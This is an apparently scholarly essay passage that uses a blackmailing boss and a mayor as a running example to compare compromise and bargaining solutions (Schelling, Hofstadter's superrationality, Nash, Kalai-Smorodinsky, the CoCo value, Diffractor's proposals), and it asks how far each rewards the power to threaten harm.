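No single row of the mayor's table gives (10, -5), so the compromise has to be an average over coin tosses or many encounters. Suppose the boss has 100 opportunities to blackmail the mayor, each with the payoffs of the running game. The reply gives no figures for this case, so the arithmetic below is a new application of its idea to the mayor's payoffs.

| Arrangement | Threats conceded | Threats refused | Boss's total | Mayor's total |
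|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the boss wants | 100 | 0 | 2000 | -1000 |
| What the mayor wants | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 threats, all conceded | 50 | 0 | 1000 | -500 |
| 100 threats, half of them refused | 50 | 50 | 950 | -5500 |
| 50 threats, with the mayor conceding at random half the time | 25 | 25 | 475 | -2750 |

Refusing half the time, which the mayor might see as the natural compromise, leaves both men worse off than halving the number of threats and complying with all of them. With 100 threats and 50 refusals, the mayor makes exactly as many concessions as he would with 50 threats and no refusals, but the boss also carries out 50 threats. The boss loses 50 from these and the mayor loses 5000. Dropping a refused threat from any plan makes both men better off. Two agents looking for a compromise will therefore cut the number of threats and leave compliance at 100%, the result the reply's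 author dislikes.

The last row shows what happens if each man goes halfway on his own. The boss threatens at half of the opportunities and the mayor resolves to concede at half, but they have no common rule about which. Their choices overlap at only 25 opportunities on average, and both do much worse than under the coordinated plan. To coordinate, they have to agree on which 50 opportunities to choose as well as how many.

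*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) examines a similar problem, in which two players must divide 100 objects of equal value before a deadline, and a division counts only if they both specify it object by object. If one player has already listed 80 objects he wants and the other has refused, they may still settle on his list once there is no more time to talk, because it is the only proposal both players know. Similarly, a boss who publishes a schedule of 80 threats gives the mayor something to match, while a mayor who would prefer 50 has to hope that they both think of the same 50. They need no schedule if the boss makes no threats or threatens at every opportunity.

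The mayor's policy also can't be to give in every time, because the boss would then gain 20 from a fifty-first threat and would make it. The compromise holds only if the mayor would refuse any threat beyond the agreed fifty and the boss expects him to. Neither would then gain if only he departed from the plan, but the same is true of a plan with 10 threats, 90, or none. The mayor can ask why his refusal can't deter the first threat if it can deter the fifty-first. The boss can ask why his commitment to threatening can't work a fifty-first time if it works the first fifty.

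### When both can threaten

If the mayor also had a file on the boss, each could threaten the other with the same stakes. Suppose whoever receives a concession gains 20 and whoever makes it loses 10. If each concedes once, both end up with 10. If the gain is only 8 and the loss is still 10, each loses 2 from the exchange, so both would rather leave each other alone. These figures, too, are additions to the running game and do not come from the reply.

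| Arrangement (payoffs to boss, mayor) | Concession worth 20, costing 10 | Concession worth 8, costing 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both can threaten, and each concedes to the other | (10, 10) | (-2, -2) |
| Both can threaten, and neither does | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Both can threaten, and a coin decides who concedes | (5, 5) | (-1, -1) |
| Only the boss can threaten, and a coin decides whether the mayor concedes | (10, -5) | (4, -5) |

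With equal leverage, then, the agents trade if a concession brings more benefit than loss, and otherwise hold back. The reply similarly suggests that agents on an equal footing would give each other what they want whenever this raises their average value. It compares this to acausal trade, in which agents who never communicate do things for each other because each predicts that the other will reciprocate.

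The two equals can both do better than the coin toss, by conceding to each other when concessions are worth 20 and by making no threats when they are worth 8. Some theories of bargaining therefore require an acceptable solution to give each side at least as much as the toss would.

The mayor who has no file can't escape in either way. He receives no concessions in return for his own when they are worth 20, and he has no threats to give up when they are worth 8. Every other mixture of outcomes in the running game leaves at least one of the men worse off than (10, -5). The mayor therefore gets only the toss, which works as a minimum for the two equals.

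The last row also shows that the midpoint does not depend on how wasteful the blackmail is. Cutting the value of a concession from 20 to 8 moves the two equals from exchanging concessions to mutual restraint, but it changes nothing for the mayor. He still loses 5 on average, even if he loses more than the boss gains when both are measured in a common unit such as money.

### Equal ability with unequal stakes

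The two commitments have the same form but very different stakes. Schelling draws this distinction for bargaining in general, where two players may have the same opportunities to make offers, refuse them and reach agreement but differ in what they stand to gain.

Bargaining theorists who assume symmetry often mean that one rule should apply to both parties. Schelling quotes John Harsanyi, who defended the assumption, as saying that the formulas for the two parties' best strategies should have the same form, with each party's figures exchanged for the other's. If the boss and the mayor swap places under such a rule, they also swap the losses of 1 and 100. The rule can still give less to whoever would lose 100, so it can treat the two men alike without giving them a result halfway between their wishes.

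Schelling denied that rational players must reach an equal result even when their positions are equal. He imagined two players who can have $100 if they agree on how to divide it, and who readily settle on $80 for one and $20 for the other. The second player accepts $20 because he correctly expects the first to demand $80, and the first demands $80 because he correctly expects the second to accept. Schelling could find no error in their reasoning without building equality into the definition of rationality. *Linking Strategic Interaction and Bargaining Theory* (Innocenti, 2008) gives a history of this disagreement between Harsanyi and Schelling. The midpoint argument therefore relies on a premise that bargaining theorists have disputed for decades.

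Another of Schelling's examples resembles the race to commit. Two players are bargaining in a room with a turnstile that lets them leave but not return. The first to leave wins by leaving behind an offer that favours himself, because the other can only accept it or get nothing. Even if a coin toss decides who starts nearer the turnstile, so that neither has an advantage beforehand, one player ends up with nearly everything.

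The midpoint can also be read as an average of outcomes. If the boss and the mayor are equally good at committing first, each might have an even chance of winning outright. The boss would get 20 and the mayor -10 if the boss won, and both would get 0 if the mayor won. The average is the midpoint, (10, -5), even though neither man has compromised. It would be worse for both if they sometimes committed at the same moment and neither backed down. Schelling thought that an analyst who looked only at such averages would learn very little about how people would play the game.

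### Superrationality

The idea that equally capable agents must reach the same answer owes much to Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He wrote to twenty friends, asking each to choose once between cooperating and defecting in a prisoner's dilemma against the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators would earn $3 each and two defectors $1 each. A defector paired with a cooperator would earn $5 and the cooperator nothing, so each friend would earn more by defecting, whatever the others did.

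Hofstadter thought they should cooperate anyway. He argued that if reasoning leads to an answer, it leads everyone to the same answer, just as two children in different states who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. So the friends would either all cooperate and earn $57 each or all defect and earn $19 each, and each would prefer $57. He called people who reason this way, and who count on one another to do so, "superrational". But fourteen friends defected and only six cooperated, one of them after tossing a coin. This is little evidence about superintelligences, but it shows that bright people can reason differently about the same problem.

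Hofstadter's argument requires each player to recognise that the others are equally able and that the dilemma is symmetric. The boss and the mayor may recognise each other as equally able, but their dilemma isn't symmetric. If they reason equally well, they should agree on what a boss in this position ought to do and what a mayor ought to do. They need not conclude that they should meet in the middle, just as two perfect chess players who agree that White is winning need not agree to a draw.

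Later formal work makes the restriction explicit. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) describes symmetry as a requirement for the players' reasoning to be identical. In *Superrational types* (2018), Tohmé and Viglizzo define the superrational choice for games where all players have the same list of actions. An action is superrational if every player does at least as well when everyone takes it as when everyone takes any other action on the list. They prove that every symmetric game has such an action. In the game of chicken, for example, superrational drivers both swerve.

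Games without symmetry may not have one. In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one would rather go to a boxing match and the other to the ballet. Going to boxing together gives them 2 and 1, going to the ballet together gives them 1 and 2, and going separately gives them nothing. No action is best for both if both take it, so there is no superrational answer. Tohmé and Viglizzo show that randomising doesn't help, even if both people must choose boxing with the same probability. (They give 1/3 and 2/3 as the two people's preferred probabilities, but these are the worst values for each. The best are 1 and 0, so the two still disagree.)

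Tohmé and Viglizzo warn that, without symmetry, players can value the consequences of actions with the same name very differently. The mayor's game shows how much the choice of names can matter. The reply uses 1 for both the boss threatening and the mayor giving in. If both output 1, the payoffs are (20, -10), and if both output 0, they are (0, 0). The boss prefers two 1s and the mayor prefers two 0s, so there is no superrational answer, just as in the battle of the sexes.

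The actions can also be labelled "stand firm" and "give way". If both men stand firm, they get (-1, -100). If both give way, the boss makes no threat, so the mayor doesn't have to make the concession he was prepared to make, and they get (0, 0). Both prefer this, so giving way satisfies the definition, and the mayor gets everything he wants. Neither set of labels leads to the midpoint. According to the reply, the labels are arbitrary. If so, superrationality can't settle the dispute, because its verdict changes with the labels.

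In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), Fourny tries to extend superrational reasoning to games without symmetry. His players predict each other correctly in every possible situation. His procedure eliminates any outcome that gives a player less than they could guarantee themselves, then repeats the test on what remains. In the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves mutual cooperation. Fourny excludes randomising and ties between payoffs, though he notes that tiny adjustments can break ties. He proves that at most one outcome can survive, but sometimes none does.

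No outcome survives the procedure in the mayor's game. The boss can guarantee himself about 0 by staying quiet, and the mayor can guarantee himself -10 by being ready to concede, so the procedure first eliminates the outcome where the threat is carried out. Then a boss who threatens is sure of 20, and a mayor who refuses is sure of about 0. No outcome gives both men what they can now guarantee themselves, so the procedure eliminates all the remaining outcomes. Each man has a strong argument for the outcome he prefers, and perfect prediction does not reconcile the two arguments.

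### Halfway between what?

Both men want to avoid a collision, but that doesn't favour 50 threats over 5 or 95. If the mayor concedes to every threat, the other man can make any number of them over 100 opportunities without a collision.

The mayor also has more to fear from a collision than the boss does. In ten refusals, the mayor would lose 1000, as much as he would by conceding at all 100 opportunities. The boss would lose 10, half of what he gets from a single concession. If the two men settle because they fear collisions, one would expect the mayor to accept something worse than the midpoint.

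The midpoint also depends on which outcomes count as the endpoints. In the story, the boss's demand is fixed at a favour worth 20 to him. If he could choose his demand, he might ask for a favour worth 180 to him and -90 to the mayor. The mayor would still rather concede than lose 100, and the midpoint would become (90, -45), so compromising there rewards the boss for demanding more.

The mayor could be just as ambitious. Suppose he wants the boss to stay quiet and also to do him a favour worth 10 to the mayor and -20 to the boss. The midpoint between this outcome, (-20, 10), and the boss's favourite, (20, -10), is (0, 0), the result when nobody makes threats. The boss will object, correctly, that he can force the mayor to do him a favour and the mayor can't do the same to him. But that changes the argument, because the boss's wish now counts only through his power to enforce it, and the midpoint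 is no longer a compromise between two equally placed reasoners.

Bargaining theory has a related difficulty. The economist Barry Nalebuff finds that Nash's conditions for a reasonable bargain can give different results depending on whether the parties measure their gains over having no agreement or their sacrifices relative to their ideal. The midpoint can look like a gain or a loss to the mayor, because it is 95 better for him than exposure but 5 worse than being left alone. For the boss, it is 11 better than carrying out his threat and 10 worse than full success.

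Zero threats is at least as natural an outcome to converge on as 50. It is the situation the mayor would be in if nobody had discovered his secrets, and it requires no schedule. Schelling thought that players converge on an outcome because something makes it stand out, and that mathematical symmetry is only one possible reason. He saw no reason to assume in advance that symmetry accounts for 99% of the effect, or only 1%. Nobody knows which outcome would stand out to two superintelligences, and it might well be one that a human would never think of.

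### Agreeing before anyone knows their role

The situation becomes symmetric if the two agents agree on a policy before they know which will be the blackmailer. Each has an even chance of either role, and a policy covers both. Superrational reasoning then applies properly, because both agents have the same options and the same prospects. The table gives each agent's average payoff per encounter.

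| Policy agreed beforehand | Concession worth 20, costing 10 | Concession worth 8, costing 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten every time, and always concede | 5 | -1 |
| Threaten half the time, and always concede | 2.5 | -0.5 |
| Never threaten | 0 | 0 |
| Threaten every time, and always refuse | -50.5 | -50.5 |

The agents would permit threats when a concession does more good than harm, and forbid them when it does more harm than good. They might choose the midpoint only if the good and harm were equal, and even then it would be one of many equally good options. Otherwise, they should always follow a practice that benefits them on average and entirely drop one that harms them.

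This agreement doesn't really support blackmail, although it seems worse for the mayor than the midpoint because he would concede at all 100 opportunities in the running game and lose 1000. It depends on the boss gaining 20 and the mayor losing 10 from each concession, not on the boss's power to ruin the mayor. Two agents who saw that a favour would help one of them more than it hurt the other could agree that whoever was able to do it would do it. Threats would only add the risk that some went wrong. If the target refused even one threat in eleven and the blackmailer carried it out, permitting threats would leave both agents worse off on average than forbidding them.

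The calculation adds one man's utilities to the other's, even though the two men's scales are separate. Multiplying all of the boss's payoffs by 0.4 doesn't change his choices, but it turns his 20 into 8 and switches the agreement from permitting threats to forbidding them. The two columns of the table could describe the same pair of men in different units. The midpoint doesn't have this weakness, because half of the threats is half on any scale. An agreement made in ignorance of roles therefore needs a common unit, such as money, or some way for each agent to compare being the boss with being the mayor.

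Agreeing in advance on whether to permit threats also requires both agents to have roughly even chances of being the blackmailer. If the blackmailer gains 20 from a concession and the victim loses 10, both agents will agree to permit threats only if each has at least a one-in-three chance of being the blackmailer. If the blackmailer gains only 8, both will agree to forbid threats only if neither has a chance above five in nine. Suppose one agent is 90% likely to be the blackmailer in the first case. If threats are permitted, he gains 17 on average and the other agent loses 7, so they disagree before the game begins.

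An updateless agent might keep to such an agreement after learning its role, but only if it gave real weight to the possibility of having been the other party. A boss who has spent thirty years collecting files on politicians may reasonably doubt that he was likely to have been the mayor.

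## Bargaining solutions that reward the power to harm

The midpoint compromise ignores how badly a collision would hurt each man. Most bargaining theory takes this into account, and the mayor usually does worse as a result. The standard rules are impartial in Harsanyi's sense, but they measure an agreement by how much each party gains over the disagreement point. A man who faces ruin without an agreement gains a great deal from almost any deal, so an impartial rule can leave him with a poor one.

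To compare the rules, let *t* be the share of opportunities where the boss makes his threat and the mayor concedes. The boss then gets 20*t* on average and the mayor gets -10*t*. The mayor wants *t* to be 0, the boss wants it to be 1, and the midpoint compromise sets it at 0.5.

### Nash's product

In *The Bargaining Problem*, John Nash (1950) asked what two equally skilled and fully informed bargainers should each expect to get. In one of his examples, Bill and Jack have goods to barter but no money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 units of utility from the trade and Jack gains 5.

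Nash reached this answer by laying down conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable solution should meet:

- No other available agreement is better for both parties.
- If the two parties' possible gains are symmetric, they gain equally.
- If the parties would choose an agreement from a long list, they would also choose it from a shorter list that includes it.
- Changing the units of one party's utility scale does not change the agreement.

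Only one rule meets all four conditions. It selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

Suppose that failing to agree leads to exposure, with payoffs of -1 for the boss and -100 for the mayor. The boss's gain from agreeing is then 20*t* + 1 and the mayor's is 100 - 10*t*, so the product is (20*t* + 1)(100 - 10*t*). This is 100 at *t* = 0, where there are no threats, 1045 at *t* = 1/2, and 1890 at *t* = 1, where the mayor concedes every time. The product increases with *t* over the whole range, so Nash's solution is *t* = 1.

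Nash's proof shows how such mild conditions can lead to this result. If the mayor always concedes, the boss gains 21 over a minor loss and the mayor gains 90 over ruin. Since units don't matter, we can rescale to make these gains equal, with each counting as 1. Every other agreement then gives a total below 2. With no threats, for example, the boss gains 0.05 and the mayor 1.11. All the real agreements therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set in which the total is never more than 2. Symmetry and efficiency select (1, 1) from the larger set. Since that agreement is also available in the real set, the third condition selects it there too.

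If the disagreement point is (0, 0) instead, the boss still gains from any concession, but the mayor now loses from it. The mayor therefore rejects every agreement with *t* above 0, and the solution is *t* = 0. The same rule gives either man everything he wants, depending on which disagreement point we choose.

Neither version quite fits the 1950 theory. Nash assumed that neither party could affect the other's welfare unless the other consented, but the boss can publish without the mayor's consent. Nash also considered only cases in which both parties could gain from an agreement, and the mayor can't gain when the disagreement point is (0, 0).

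In the running game, the size of the threat matters only up to a point. Exposure harms the mayor as much as 10 concessions would, and it harms the boss by one-twentieth of what he gains from a concession. Nash's *t* is half the difference between these figures, (10 − 0.05)/2 = 4.975, but it is capped at 1 because the mayor can't concede more than once per encounter. If exposure harmed the mayor by only 20.5, the equivalent of 2.05 concessions, the formula would still give exactly 1.

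### Zeuthen's concession rule

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had described a haggling process in 1930 that leads to the same outcome. At each stage, each party works out its risk limit, the highest chance of breakdown it would accept rather than take the other's current offer. The party with the lower limit makes the next concession.

The boss starts by demanding *t* = 1, and the mayor offers *t* = 0. If the boss accepts, he gets 0. If he holds out, he gets 20 if the mayor gives way and -1 if talks break down, so he does better by holding out as long as the chance of a breakdown is below 20/21, or about 95%. If the mayor accepts the boss's demand, he gets -10. If he holds out, he gets 0 if the boss gives way and -100 if talks break down, so his limit is 1/10. Because the mayor's limit is lower, he has to improve his offer.

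Meeting the boss halfway doesn't help the mayor. If the mayor offers *t* = 0.5, the boss's limit falls to 10/21, or 48%, but the mayor's falls to 1/19, or 5%. The mayor's limit stays lower however much he has offered, so he keeps conceding until he gives in completely.

Harsanyi later showed that this agrees with Nash's solution because the party with the lower risk limit always has the proposal with the smaller product of gains. The product is 100 for the mayor's opening offer and 1890 for the boss's demand.

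Zeuthen's rule makes it easy to see why the mayor does so badly, but it isn't obvious that rational bargainers would follow it. A risk limit is the risk a person would tolerate, which may differ from the risk he faces. A mayor who is sure that the boss will back down has no reason to improve his offer, even if his limit is 1%. If a breakdown would merely leave the mayor at 0, he would lose nothing by holding out with an offer of *t* = 0, so no risk of a breakdown would make him improve it.

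### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Nash's third condition is the most disputed. It implies that agreements the parties have ruled out make no difference, even those a party might have hoped for. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed a different set of four axioms with a different unique solution. They criticized Nash's solution for lacking monotonicity, as Adam and Ehud Kalai explain in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011). Roughly, this means that when new agreements allow one party to have more at every level of the other's payoff, Nash's solution can leave the first party with less.

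Their solution finds the most that each party could gain over the disagreement point without leaving the other worse off than at that point, then gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum gain. With disagreement at (-1, -100), the boss could gain at most 21 and the mayor at most 100. Setting (20*t* + 1)/21 equal to (100 - 10*t*)/100 gives a *t* of about 0.90. Each man then gets 91% of his maximum gain, for payoffs of roughly (18.1, -9.0).

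The mayor escapes one threat in ten because the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives some weight to his best possible outcome. If all agreements with *t* below 0.5 are ruled out, Nash's solution stays at 1, since nobody was going to choose them. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution rises to 0.95, because the most the mayor can gain has fallen from 100 to 95.

The next table shows how the two solutions change with the harm to the mayor. Carrying out the threat always lowers the boss's payoff by 1, and the payoffs from a concession stay the same.

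| Cost of exposure to the mayor | Nash's *t* | Kalai-Smorodinsky *t* |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 15.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 20.5 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1000 | 1 | 0.99 |

Both solutions give the midpoint in the top row, where exposure (10.5) is barely worse for the mayor than conceding (10). His risk limit is therefore 10/10.5, which equals the boss's 20/21, and the two men's positions are symmetric apart from their units. Either solution gives the midpoint only if the mayor is nearly indifferent between conceding and having his secrets published.

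A larger threat never hurts the boss under either solution. Under Nash's solution, it stops helping once the mayor concedes every time. Under the other, it always helps a little, though increasing the threat from 100 to 1000 changes *t* by less than a tenth. The boss can gain only a limited amount from threatening harm in the running game because the boss has only one favour to ask for.

### Choosing the threats first

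So far the boss's threat has been fixed in advance. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended his theory to situations where the parties can make threats, so he had to explain which threats they would choose. An earlier version, written for the RAND Corporation in 1950, derives a solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation.

The model has two stages. In the first, each party commits to what it will do if they fail to agree, and these commitments determine the disagreement point. In the second, the parties apply Nash's bargaining solution to that point. Each party foresees this and chooses its threat for its effect on the final agreement, rather than because it would want to carry the threat out. Nash also assumed that the parties could enforce their agreement, so the mayor doesn't have to worry that the boss will take the favour and publish anyway.

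The mayor has no threat to make, so he has no choice in the first stage. The boss can commit to leaving the mayor alone, which leads to *t* = 0, or to publishing, which leads to *t* = 1. He can also commit to publishing with probability *p*. The disagreement point is then (-*p*, -100*p*), and Nash's *t* is 4.975*p*, up to a maximum of 1. A one-in-ten chance of exposure gets him almost to the midpoint, and a chance of slightly over one in five gets him everything. A boss with a damaging enough secret can therefore get everything by threatening a fairly small chance of exposure.

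### The money version and the CoCo value

Now suppose the mayor can pay the boss any amount of cash. Releasing the secrets costs the mayor $100 and the boss $1, and silence costs nothing. We assume that a dollar is worth the same to both men and that neither minds risk, so we can measure their payoffs in dollars.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, study games of this kind. They show that the variable-threat solutions of Nash and several later theorists, which can differ when nobody can pay, all coincide when payments are possible. They call the common answer the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. In the mayor's case, the formula is:

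Boss's value = ½ × best joint total + ½ × boss's advantage

Mayor's value = ½ × best joint total - ½ × boss's advantage

The best joint total is the largest sum of payoffs the two can reach by working together. The boss's advantage comes from an imaginary contest in which he tries to finish as far ahead of the mayor as possible and the mayor tries to stop him. The contest is used only to measure what each man could do to the other.

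Silence gives the best joint total, 0. If the boss released the secrets, he would have -1 and the mayor -100, a difference of 99. The boss's value is therefore half of that, 49.5, and the mayor's is -49.5. To reach these values, the boss stays silent and the mayor pays him $49.50.

Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, explain why only the difference between the two disagreement payoffs matters. When the parties can pay each other money, they split equally whatever they save by agreeing. The boss and the mayor would lose 101 between them if the secrets came out, so each gets 50.5 more than he would from exposure. The boss ends up with 49.5 instead of -1, and the mayor with -49.5 instead of -100. A threat that lowered both men's disagreement payoffs by the same amount would increase the saving but leave the mayor's payment unchanged.

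| Threat in the money version | Boss's advantage | Payment to the boss |
|---|---|---|
| Costs the mayor 100 and the boss 1 | 99 | 49.5 |
| Costs the mayor 1000 and the boss 1 | 999 | 499.5 |
| Costs the mayor 100 and the boss 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Costs the mayor 100 and the boss 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Each man can impose a loss of 100 on the other at a cost of 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, each man would carry out his threat in the contest, because otherwise he would finish 99 behind. They would both lose 101 and finish level, so neither has an advantage to bargain with. An equal file on the boss is therefore worth $49.50 to the mayor, even though he never uses it.

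The payments here keep rising with the harm, unlike in the running game. The boss is no longer limited to a single favour, so every extra dollar of harm earns him 50 cents.

The midpoint compromise doesn't avoid this result. The mayor would pay up to $100 to prevent exposure. The boss would pay up to $1 to avoid carrying out his threat, so the mayor's best possible deal is to receive $1. The midpoint between these extremes is a payment of $49.50 to the boss. The earlier midpoint seemed easier on the mayor than Nash's solution because the rules of the running example fixed the boss's demand at a small favour.

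Kalai and Kalai developed the theory with more ordinary disputes in mind. In one of their examples, two hot-dog sellers must each choose between an airport, where customers want 40 hot dogs, and a beach, where they want 100. The first seller makes $1 on each hot dog and the second makes $2. If both choose the same place, they split its sales. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $50 and $100. If the first went to the airport instead, their combined earnings would rise to $240. The CoCo value gives the first $95 and the second $145, so the second pays the first $55 to stay away from the beach.

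Here too, each seller's threat sets the payment, but the threat is only to go to the beach, which each would do anyway. The boss would have no reason to publish apart from the threat. The formula gives a sensible answer for the sellers, but it treats both kinds of threat alike, so it also pays a blackmailer.

### How the axioms lead to a payment

The CoCo value also has axioms behind it. For games without private information, Kalai and Kalai use five:

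- The parties' values add up to the best joint total.
- Adding a constant to all of a party's payoffs adds the same constant to its value.
- Giving a party an extra action never lowers its value.
- If a party gets more than its opponent in every outcome, its value is at least as high as its opponent's.
- Adding an action that only duplicates a mixture of existing actions changes nothing.

None of these refers to threats, but together they imply that the mayor must pay. We can see how by subtracting 49.5 from each of the boss's payoffs in the money version and adding 49.5 to each of the mayor's. Silence then gives (-49.5, 49.5) and exposure gives (-50.5, -50.5).

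In a first version of the game, the boss can only publish, and the mayor has a button that stops him and gives both men 0. The men then get equal payoffs in every outcome, so by the fourth axiom their values must be equal. (The axiom requires one party to be strictly ahead, but an arbitrarily small change to the payoffs meets that condition.) The best joint total is 0, so each man's value is 0.

Next, restoring the boss's option of staying silent can't lower his value, by the third axiom. Removing the mayor's button takes away an action, which can't raise the mayor's value. The joint total is still 0, so the boss's value can't fall. He therefore gets at least 0 in the adjusted game, which means at least 49.5 in the original. By a similar argument, the mayor gets at least -49.5, so the payment is exactly 49.5.

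The weak point is the step that gives the boss more options. We began with a boss whose only option was to publish, and a mayor might reasonably pay to stop him. We then assumed that a boss who could have stayed silent deserved at least as much.

### What a threat costs the person who makes it

Lloyd Shapley's older approach would pay the boss slightly more. It counts what each party can guarantee for itself whatever the other does, but ignores what the other would lose by doing its worst. The boss can guarantee himself 0 by staying silent and the mayor can guarantee himself only -100, so the mayor pays the boss half the difference, $50. The boss would still get $50 if publishing cost him $100 instead of $1, whereas the CoCo value would then give him nothing.

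Kohlberg and Neyman prefer the newer approach because it counts the damage a threat does to the party making it. In one of their examples, the first player can let the game proceed, with payoffs of (1, 5) or (2, 4) depending on the other player's choice, or wreck it so that both get nothing. The best joint total is 6. The CoCo value is (3, 3), even though the ordinary equilibrium is (1, 5). If wrecking the game can lower the first player's payoff by 1, the CoCo value changes to (2.5, 3.5). Shapley's approach gives (3.5, 2.5) in both cases.

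In *Games of threats* (2018), Kohlberg and Neyman generalize this idea. A "game of threats" assigns each group of players a number, which can represent how far that group could finish ahead of everyone else. Each group's number is the negative of its opponents' number. Kohlberg and Neyman show that close counterparts of Shapley's axioms determine a single value for each player, which is an average of the numbers for the groups that include him. In the mayor's case, the boss alone has 99 and the two men together have 0, so the boss's value is the average of those numbers, 49.5.

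The later paper derives a value for ordinary games from a different set of axioms. One of them, "balanced threats," requires everyone's value to be zero if no group could finish ahead of its opponents and the best joint total is zero. Kohlberg and Neyman apply the value to public officials who might take bribes. An official who can approve or reject a project but has no stake in it has a value of half the project's worth. If he has one license to give and ten applicants whose projects are each worth $100, his value is about $91, because he can easily replace any applicant who won't pay.

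A blackmailer does better with threats that he can aim at one target at a time. Suppose a boss loses nothing by publishing what he knows, and each of many mayors would lose $100 from exposure. He can collect $50 from each mayor if he has a separate file on each, but only about $25 if he has a single file that would ruin them all. He can't use the single file to punish those who refuse without also ruining those who pay. By the same arithmetic, an official who must approve or reject a large number of projects together gets only a quarter of their total worth.

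### Is the payment a prediction or a recommendation?

The usual defence of these solutions is that they describe what agents can get if they can commit to threats. An official's power over building permits is worth something to him whether or not he should have it. Kohlberg and Neyman suggest that measuring the value of such power could help governments design penalties to deter bribery. They also argue that the wrecking threat in their example "cannot be ignored" once the players are negotiating, though it would not be credible in a purely competitive analysis.

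Kalai and Kalai, by contrast, present the CoCo value mainly as a guide for arbitrators who want an efficient and fair result, and say they are not trying to describe how people behave. That makes sense for the hot-dog sellers. But an arbitrator who told the mayor to pay $49.50 for silence would be helping the boss collect, and it is hard to see how that would be fair.

If the theory is meant to describe how committed agents behave, it must explain why they would reach this particular agreement. Osborne and Pitchik raised this problem in *Profit-sharing in a collusive industry*, which uses Nash's variable-threat solution to study colluding firms. They valued the solution because it gives a unique answer, but said it lacked a well-formulated basis in the choices of self-interested players. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, offer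 a firmer basis by developing a suggestion that Nash made but did not pursue. They then apply similar reasoning to players who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off model.

The result also depends on which commitments the model allows. In the first stage of Nash's model, each man can commit to what he will do if talks fail, but not to what he will accept if they go ahead. The boss can therefore commit to publishing if there is no deal, but he can't commit to a final demand of $99, and the mayor can't commit to paying nothing. The payment of $49.50 assumes that both men can commit to doing harm but not to refusing a deal. Agents who could make every kind of commitment might get a different result.

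### The incentive to invent harms

The most practical objection comes from Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer, who argues in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that if everyone used the CoCo value to divide gains, everyone would have a reason to invent nastier ways of hurting each other before negotiating. They could benefit from these threats without carrying them out. Suppose one agent becomes able to take an action that it doesn't care about but that another agent would pay $1,000 to avoid. The first agent could then demand $500 not to take it.

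In the money version, the boss's payment rises by $450 if he finds a secret that would cost the mayor $1,000 instead of $100, so he would spend up to $450 looking for one. The mayor would spend up to $45 to reduce his potential loss from $100 to $10. None of this spending produces anything that either man values for its own sake.

The incentive remains when both sides can acquire a threat. Suppose neither man has a file, but either can compile one for $20. Publishing it would cost the publisher $1 and the other man $100. If they expect to settle by the CoCo value, their payoffs after paying for any files are as follows.

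| Payoffs (boss, mayor) | Mayor has no file | Mayor compiles a file |
|---|---|---|
| Boss has no file | (0, 0) | (-49.5, 29.5) |
| Boss compiles a file | (29.5, -49.5) | (-20, -20) |

Each man does better by compiling a file, whatever the other does, so both compile one and end up $20 poorer, with no payments and no secrets released. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever a file costs less than $49.50. Under the CoCo value, the men never waste anything by carrying out their threats, but they can still waste money on acquiring them.

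Diffractor also doubts that these threats should count. An agent threatens an act that hurts both sides only because it expects the other to settle. If negotiations sometimes failed, it would wish it had committed to something else. On this view, a disagreement point deserves respect only if each side would want to play its part once talks had broken down. Diffractor proposes giving up the axiom about extra actions to avoid rewarding disagreement points that fail this test.

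A commenter on the post replies that this reasoning doesn't apply to agents who choose whole policies in advance. Such an agent may commit to a harmful fallback because the policy gets it a better deal, even if it would regret carrying it out. The updateless reasoning that supports the mayor's refusal therefore also supports the boss's threat.

The same commenter points out that if a rule ignores threats an agent wouldn't want to carry out, agents would gain by changing their preferences before bargaining so that they did want to carry them out. A boss who had taught himself to enjoy ruining mayors would again have a threat that counted. The commenter admits that this argument is not very strong, since agents may also have reasons to misrepresent or alter their preferences under the CoCo value. Still, to stop rewarding the power to harm, a rule must do more than check whether a threat is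 sincere.

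## Bargaining rules designed to ignore threats

The proof that the mayor must pay $49.50 relies on Kalai and Kalai's axiom that an extra action never lowers an agent's value. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor uses the game of chicken to show that giving up this axiom is reasonable. Suppose a driver's car has no steering wheel, through no fault of his own, so it can only go straight. A sensible opponent will swerve, and the driver does well. If a mechanic then fits a steering wheel, the opponent can fairly ask the driver to swerve some of the time, and the driver does worse. The boss's option of staying silent is like the steering wheel, because the mayor can ask the boss to use it.

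### Fallbacks that nobody would want to change

Diffractor's first repair allows only fallbacks in which each side does the best it can for itself, given what the other does. The two sides still split equally whatever they save by agreeing.

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Diffractor prefers a wider class called correlated equilibria, in which both sides can follow a shared random signal and neither gains by disobeying it. A traffic light works like this, since a driver who sees red would rather stop than drive into cross traffic. Any average of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, which isn't true of Nash equilibria, and correlated equilibria are much easier to compute.

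In the money version, the boss gets -1 from releasing the secrets and 0 from silence, so he would stay silent if talks failed. The fallback is then (0, 0), so an agreement would save neither of them anything, and the mayor pays nothing.

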